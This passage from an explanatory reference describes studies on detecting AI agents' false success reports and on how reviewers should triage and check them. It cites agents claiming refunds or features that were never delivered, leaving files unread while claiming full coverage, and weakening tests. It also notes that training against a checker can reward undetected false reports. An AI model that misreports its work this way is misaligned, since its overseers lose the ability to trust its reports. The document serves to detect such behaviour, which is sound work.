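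Labelling those examples takes the most work. About one in ten of the airline and retail runs was a false success. At that rate, a company would have to check roughly 1,000 runs to find 100 false successes. Once trained, the classifier takes 1.19 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a call to an LLM judge. It can score every run, but the score doesn't show which claim is wrong.

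### Judges that assess the whole task

An LLM judge needs no labelled examples, so it is an obvious first choice for a new kind of work. Advani gave five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) 295 customer service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. One version of the prompt included a checklist, another asked the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn, and others left out some or all of what the agent had said.

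The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.640. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the official task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

Advani attributes this mainly to confident wording. The judges were much more likely to call a run a failure when the agent had admitted failing. In a comparison of false successes with honest failures, their AUROC was 0.18 to 0.30. Both kinds of run had failed, so an ideal judge would rate them alike and score about 0.5. The judges usually rated the false successes as more complete.

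Confident wording can't be the whole problem, though. If it were, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have judged much better without seeing it, but removing the agent's closing message raised its score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the agent had said gave 0.605.

Advani also reports that the judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges were again asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The right answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld because Advani had trained it for a different task, separating false successes from honest failures.

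The customer service result is therefore the stronger evidence against the judges. Even there, adding the best judge's score to the classifier's, with three-quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

Judges do catch some false claims. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge could generally identify runs in which the agent claimed success but its tool calls showed that it hadn't completed the task. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but the tool call that sent the email contained no attachment. The judge marked the requirement as unmet. A missing field in one tool call is much easier to find than an error spread over a long conversation about refunds.

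People can also check what a judge finds. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its agent tests for cheating. Human reviewers validated every case of successful cheating that CAISI published. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases the model missed, and CAISI warns that there may be some.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built a checker that judges individual claims instead of whole tasks. FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any of Advani's judges. It receives a complete report and the trace up to that point, but nothing that the user or agent wrote afterwards. It then works as follows:

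1. It identifies the checkable claims in the report.
2. It compares each claim with the records, guided by the four categories of false claim that the researchers had found earlier. For a claim of completion, for example, it considers how much of the required work the records cover.
3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared this method with a plain request to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" For the plain request, the model could read and search the same trace but had no categories to guide it and no set answer format. They scored both methods on the 2,356 claims from their random sample of reports.

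Recall is the share of false claims that a checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged claims that are false. The counts below are estimated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| False claims caught | About 420 | About 290 |
| False claims missed | About 60 | About 190 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | About 40 | About 80 |

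In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in that part of the report. FaithDetector also raised false alarms, including one about the `package-lock.json` claim described earlier.

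The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design helped because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it tests two whole procedures and doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. The plain request let the model stop after naming a few problems, whereas FaithDetector had to work through the report claim by claim. Some of the improvement may come from checking more claims.

The scores may also be slightly too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output, and a shared error would count as a correct result. Recall covers only the claims the annotators listed, so a false claim they left out doesn't count as missed. All the reports came from public coding projects, and nobody has tested FaithDetector on customer service runs like Advani's.

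### Why the results for judges differ

Advani's judges and FaithDetector are both language models that read traces, yet one study found them little better than guessing and the other found them accurate. Part of the difference is in the measures. A checker that answers only yes or no has an AUROC equal to the average of its recall and the share of true claims it leaves unflagged:

- FaithDetector: (0.870 + 0.978) ÷ 2 = 0.92
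- Plain request: (0.597 + 0.958) ÷ 2 = 0.78

On this scale, even the plain request to GPT-6 Astra scored well above the 0.640 of Advani's best judge. FaithDetector's categories therefore can't account for the whole gap between the studies, which differ in several other ways:

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Do the records support this claim? |
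| Judge models | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | One model from 2026 |
| Source of the right answer | A program that compared the final database with the required state | People who compared each claim with the trace |
| Work | Simulated customer service | Real coding sessions |

To judge a whole task, a model has to work out everything the task required and notice if any part is missing or wrong. To check a single claim, it can usually go straight to a particular file, command or number. The early and final versions of the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues fit this explanation. The model did badly in the early version, where it had to judge fabrication in general, but was useful in the final version, where it only looked for drift.

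The newer model is plausibly better at the job regardless of the question, but nobody appears to have run GPT-6 Astra on Advani's 295 conversations.

How the right answer was determined could matter just as much. Yang and colleagues' annotators used the same records that FaithDetector read, so it had the evidence for every scored claim. Checking a database can reveal errors that are harder to recognise in a conversation, such as a refund of the wrong amount. However, Advani's judges did no better when given the official specification of what the agent should have done.

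*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it can inspect the finished work. It used five recorded runs of each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In 36 tasks, some runs had passed the official tests and others had failed, and the judge had to choose one that had passed.

GPT-5.6 Luna chose a passing run in 24 of the 36 tasks when it used only the transcripts. The researchers then rebuilt the files each run had left behind and had the same model check them in separate roles. In one role, the model wrote the conditions for success from the task description, without seeing the agent's report, so the agent could not lower the standard to "the provided tests pass". In other roles, it proposed checks, ran them and reviewed the evidence. The transcript alone was not enough for a claim about the finished work to pass. With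 this method, the model chose a passing run in 30 of the 36 tasks.

The result supports opening the files, but access to them may not explain the whole gain, because the second version also did far more work. Runs could tie for first place, and a task counted as a success if any tied run had passed. In the published results for an earlier method, a different model had already reached about 28 using only transcripts. The experiment was about choosing the best run, not detecting false reports.

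No published study appears to have established why Advani's judges did so much worse than FaithDetector. To find out, researchers could have older and newer models judge the same runs, ask them about both the whole task and each claim, and score both kinds of answer against the final state of the system. Until then, a reviewer has good reason to ask a judge about specific claims and to require evidence for each verdict, but no good reason to expect FaithDetector's scores from another model or on another kind of work.

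### Finding the step where an error began

Even when a checker's verdict is correct, the reviewer may still have to search a long trace for the error. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the step that caused a wrong answer, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led the agent to the right result. In the case of the wrong revenue total, a checker should point to the step where the agent accepted half the table, not to the final sentence.

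The test used 693 traces, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. Thirteen models judged whether each answer was wrong and then named the step that caused the error.

| | Share of steps correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.7% |
| Average of eight open models | 10.9% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 41.1% |

Errors in using tools were the hardest to find. The proprietary models identified the right step in 11.6% of these cases on average, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 19.4%. (The detailed results show that 11.6% is an average, though the paper's abstract can be read as giving it as the best score.) These errors include leaving out a necessary tool call, which puts no suspicious line in the trace.

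GPT-5 also did worse on longer traces, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of traces with five steps or fewer but only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the trace one step at a time and decided after each step whether an error had occurred. However, this took about 25,500 tokens per trace instead of 7,400, and GPT-5 became slightly worse at judging whether the final answer was wrong. The traces averaged fewer than eight steps, so the same method would use many more tokens on a coding session with hundreds of calls.

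Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing every trace on which four models agreed about both the verdict and the step, which left the cases most likely to confuse a model. Human annotators also disagreed at first about the responsible step in about a fifth of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, models also did poorly on a different test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the best model scored only 11% on TRAIL, a set of 148 annotated traces for locating errors.

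A reviewer should treat the step that a checker flags as a place to start reading. The excerpt and reason that come with a verdict are more useful than the step number because the reviewer can check them directly against the trace.

### Training agents against a checker

A developer may want to use a checker to train agents as well as to screen their reports. But a false report that the checker misses earns as much reward as a true one, so training can make such reports more common. The checker's recall would then fall below the figure researchers measured, which came from reports by agents that had never trained against it. Yang and colleagues warn that this could happen with detectors like theirs.

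The problem is familiar from automatic tests of code. CAISI explains that a scoring program may not fully capture what its designers want. For example, they may want an agent to repair a fault, while the program only checks that the tests pass.

The risk that persuasive text will sway a checker probably depends on what the checker reads. Such text may sway a checker that mainly reads the agent's own account, but it can't change a database or add a command to the trace. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward that it couldn't earn by describing its work well. Half of the reward depended on code checks of its tool calls, a quarter on whether its answer was exactly right, and a quarter on how closely its calls followed a correct example. On kinds of task it had not trained on, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance with the rules by 17.5. However, the tasks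 were artificial, and the experiment didn't measure the honesty of written reports.

Yang and colleagues suggest testing a reward before using it in training. Researchers would take one piece of finished work and write three reports on it: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one that hedges so much it conceals real progress. The work should get the same score each time, and the accurate report should get the highest report score.

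## Deciding which reports to check, and how thoroughly

Someone who receives a few agent reports a week can check each one closely, but a team that receives a thousand has to choose which to check and how thoroughly. That choice should depend on the warning signs in each report and how much harm a false claim would do if someone acted on it.

### Three depths of check

| Depth | What the reviewer does | What it reveals about the date parser |
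|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the report and the diff | The agent first changed only eight of the 12 callers |
| Match | Also looks in the trace for the record behind each main claim | The agent made its last edit after the test run |
| Rerun | Repeats the check outside the agent's session, or looks up the result at its source | Whether all 212 tests pass on the committed code |

Reviewers who rerun a check should not repeat the action it verifies. For example, to find out whether a refund worked, a reviewer looks for it in the payment provider's records rather than issuing a second one.

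A deletion calls for the same approach. In *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a user describes asking an agent to tidy a folder of notes. The agent reported deleting 474 files and explained what each had contained. The user believed the report but still opened the commit, counted the deletions again, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. Everything matched. When an agent only reads and reports, the user just considers whether its answer is plausible.

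A small sample like this is good at finding faults that affect everything but much worse at finding occasional ones. If one spreadsheet row in 20 were wrong, a sample of eight rows would contain no wrong ones about two-thirds of the time.

### Matching the depth to the risk

| If the claim is false and someone acts on it | No warning signs | At least one warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is easy to notice and undo, as in a prototype or a draft | Read | Match |
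| Other people or agents will build on it, as with a merge into shared code or a figure in a plan | Match | Rerun |
| The damage is serious or hard to undo, as with deployment, security, deletion or payment | Rerun | Rerun |

These pairings are a rule of thumb that no study has tested. They apply to individual claims, so some parts of a report may need a more thorough check than others. For example, a deployment report might also mention how many to-do items remain, which the reviewer can skim.

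Reports about deployment, security, deletion and payment get the most thorough check even when they show no signs of fabrication, because a false report may show none. The airline agent that falsely reported a $686 refund gave an exact amount in a confident message. Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer who accepts a false claim of this kind may skip a security check or rely on a fix that isn't in the running version.

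The middle row covers claims that seem harmless today but will guide later work. Yang and colleagues point out that whoever resumes a task usually reads the report without retracing the work behind it, so a false claim that passes one review may never be checked again.

Several reports can also each be accurate but together miss part of the job. The user with the 474 deletions had eight agents convert eight code repositories at the same time. Each reported its own work correctly, but none had updated the shared tracking document, because each assumed that another agent might be editing it. When several agents share a job, someone has to compare their reports with the full list of required tasks.

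### What a flag costs in reviews

An automatic detector can provide one of the warning signs by scoring every report and flagging the highest-scoring ones. Advani published results for the customer service classifier at three flag rates. About 7% of the runs in that comparison were false successes, so 1,000 reports of completed work would include about 70 false ones.

| Reports flagged | False reports caught | True reports flagged | False reports missed | Review time at ten minutes each |
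|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 36 (51%) | 14 | 34 | 8 hours |
| 100 (10%) | 50 (72%) | 50 | 20 | 17 hours |
| 200 (20%) | 62 (89%) | 138 | 8 | 33 hours |
| All 1,000 | 70 (100%) | 930 | 0 | 167 hours |

The ten minutes are an assumption, and so is the reviewer's ability to recognise every false report. Even so, the table shows that returns diminish quickly. The first 50 reviews find 36 false reports, the next 50 find 14, the next 100 find 12, and the remaining 800 would find only eight.

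Flagging 200 reports instead of 100 therefore takes about 83 minutes of review for each additional false report caught. That is worthwhile if missing a false report typically does more damage than losing 83 minutes of review time. Going from 200 to all 1,000 takes nearly 17 hours for each additional false report.

At a flag rate of 10%, Advani's 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 63% to 80%, or from 44 to 56 of the 70 false reports. The catch rates also look too high for new kinds of work, because together they imply an AUROC of about 0.91. That is close to the classifier's 0.940 on tasks that were probably in its training data and well above its 0.825 on new ones.

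Advani also reports that the detector catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best LLM judge at the same flag rate. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures are consistent with a test set in which nearly half the runs were false successes. On such a set, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could catch only about 21% of the false successes, and the actual judge caught 13%. The judge's low AUROC is better evidence of its weakness.

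### What a flag means at different base rates

When the detector flags 10% of all reports, it flags 72% of the false ones and 5.4% of the true ones (50 of 930). A false report is therefore about 13 times as likely as a true one to be flagged (the likelihood ratio).

To find out how likely a flagged report is to be false, a reviewer multiplies the odds before the flag by this ratio. With 70 false reports and 930 true ones, the odds are 70 ÷ 930, or about 0.075. Multiplying by 13.3 gives odds of 1, which is a 50% chance. The same detector, with its threshold unchanged, would give very different results at other base rates:

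| Base rate | Reports flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged report is false | Chance that an unflagged report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67 | 21% | 0.6% |
| 7% | 100 | 50% | 2.2% |
| 37% | 300 | 89% | 15% |

The 2% is close to the rate of severe overselling that Transluce found in public coding sessions, and the 37% is the share of coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found any false claim. At 2%, most flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every flagged report would mostly reject good work. At 37%, nearly all flagged reports are false, but so are about one in seven unflagged reports, so the lack of a flag is a poor reason to skip a report.

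A team should therefore estimate the base rate for its own tasks, since it can be very high for some of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A report that claims to cover a whole set of files therefore deserves suspicion even without other signs of fabrication.

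The table assumes that the detector works equally well in every setting, but Advani's results contradict this. The AUROC fell to about 0.7 when the classifier moved between airline and retail conversations, and nobody has tested it on coding reports. If the likelihood ratio fell to 3, for example, a flagged report would have a 6%, 18% or 64% chance of being false at the three base rates. A team needs some labelled reports of its own before it can estimate that chance.

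### Why the signs don't multiply

Reviewers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several warning signs only if the signs are independent among true reports and among false ones. Often they aren't, because they share a cause. Suppose a report gives no test count and the trace contains no test output, and each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying gives 25, but if the two signs always occur together, the combined ratio is still 5.

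Multiplying the two ratios gives 25, which would raise the chance that the report is false from a base rate of 7% to 65%. But if both signs appear whenever the agent hasn't run the tests, the second adds no information, so the combined ratio is still 5 and the chance is 27%.

Automatic checkers can overlap in the same way. Advani found a correlation of 0.41 between the detector's scores and the best judge's. Some of this may come from both being right, but they may also make the same mistakes, so a team can't treat flags from both as independent warnings.

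No published study appears to give reliable ratios for combinations of the four signs in this reference. A reviewer can instead decide how thoroughly to check a report based on its most serious sign, and ask whether the other signs have a separate cause. A wrong commit hash and an unexplained deletion probably have separate causes, so the reviewer should investigate both.

### Estimating what the flags miss

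A team that reviews only flagged reports learns how many flags were right, but not how many false reports got through. In the example with 100 flags, about 20 false reports remain among the 900 unflagged ones. To estimate this number, the team has to check a random sample of the 900. It should use the most thorough check, because a quick read may miss the same false reports that the detector missed.

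Suppose the team samples 100 and finds two false reports. An estimated 2% of the 900, or 18 reports, are then false. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from 3 to about 60 at 95% confidence. With 50 false reports already caught, the detector's recall would be about 74%, but it could be as low as 45% or as high as 94%. Finding no false reports in the sample wouldn't show that the detector had caught everything. If 20 remained among the 900, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 9% of the time.

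A more precise estimate needs a much larger sample. The usual formula for the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

where *p* is the expected miss rate and *e* is the acceptable error. For a miss rate of 2.2% and an error of one percentage point either way, *n* is about 830. Because there are only 900 reports to draw from, a standard correction reduces this to about 430, which is still nearly half of them.

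A team can spread this work out by checking 50 unflagged reports a week, which would reach 830 in about 17 weeks. The weekly results can be combined only if the agent, the tasks and the detector stay the same. If the model changes halfway through, for example, the older results may no longer apply.

The sample of unflagged reports must be random. Reviewers who pick reports that look suspicious will overestimate the miss rate, and those who pick the shortest ones may underestimate it. Mixing the sample with the flagged reports and hiding which are which also helps reviewers check both equally carefully.

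### How developers review agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for professional work. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the group's habits may not be typical.

These developers already adjusted their checks to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They put most of their effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result, and rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

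Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that the developers used in their reviews:

| Shortcut | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | The agent may have dropped or changed some of the steps |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the requirement, or the agent may have weakened them |
| Skimming the output, summary or reasoning for anything odd | An important change may be a single line, or missing from the summary |
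| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer is least able to recognise a mistake there |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because the developers couldn't read everything the agents produced. The last one is the most worrying for triage because it leads developers to check less where they know least. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

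Developers also described having to start their review again after each correction, because an agent that repairs one fault may change something else. They could compare the new version with the last one they reviewed to see only what had changed since. They would still need to rerun any tests that those changes could affect.

### How well people catch faulty work

Choosing the right reports helps only if the reviewer then notices what is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a planted defect. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

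Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but only 35 tasks included a check that was aimed at the task's requirements and produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35, participants saw the evidence but misread it.

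A reviewer with ten minutes will usually learn more from one test that could prove the agent's claim wrong than from several that repeat what the agent did. One task was to compute a running total of a member's charges, and the planted code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this fault. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

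Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Those who found a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A team should therefore send its most important claims to people who know the subject, even if they rarely use agents.

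Performance also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result is still a reason to tell reviewers which false reports they missed. The random sample of unflagged reports can supply that information.

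The experiment tested whether people could find faults in code, not false statements in a report. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people did a task closer to a reviewer's. They used a record of a web-search agent's steps and screenshots to judge its answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
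| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 3 min 53 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. The counts in the third row, derived from the published averages, show that participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one.

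People were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they used the new display, though with only 12 participants this effect is uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green ticks may have contributed, since a tick also appeared whenever the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Even if the effect is not real, the design has a weakness for reviewers, who need a list of requirements that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of meeting them.

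In the earlier example, the detector would still send reviewers 50 of the 70 false reports. If they catch only about half of the false reports they examine, as in this experiment, they would stop about 25. A flag might make reviewers look harder, but neither experiment tested this. For high-stakes claims, a rerun with a clear pass or fail result is safer than a second reading.

### Checking every report or only some

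Yang and colleagues argue that reviewers should check reports routinely, not only when something looks suspicious. Their main reason is the high base rate of fabrication in their random sample. They also say that in the cases they traced, the problem came to light only because a user challenged the agent. This second reason is weaker because they had selected only cases discovered this way.

The case for selective checking is that reviewers' time is limited. Dissanayake and colleagues write that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that following and criticising an agent's every step was "not scalable".

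Reviewers may also become careless in routine checks when nearly every report is true. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second group had six participants, so the researchers call this result suggestive.

The cost of each approach depends on how much damage a false claim does. A check pays for itself when

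*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the report is false, *d* is the chance that the check reveals it, *L* is the loss that the check would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches half of all false reports. It is worth doing if a false report would cost more than about 22 minutes at a base rate of 37%, two hours at 7%, or seven hours at 2%.

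For comparison, the recorded follow-up in Yang and colleagues' study averaged about 13 minutes. Even with the user's own time and any damage added, the total for a minor claim could be less than 22 minutes. If a security fix never reached the live service, the loss could be equivalent to far more than seven hours, which would justify the check even at the lowest base rate.

The two positions overlap, because Yang and colleagues also say that how thoroughly to check a report should depend on the decision it supports. They suggest building the checks into a team's existing review, testing and deployment steps. An automatic test run on every upload takes almost no reviewer time, so it is worth having even when few reports are false.

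A team that can read every report and diff should do so, and should inspect traces and rerun work only for the claims that need it. If there are too many reports to read, the team can review the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Someone should still verify every claim about deployment, security, deletion or payment before anyone relies on it.
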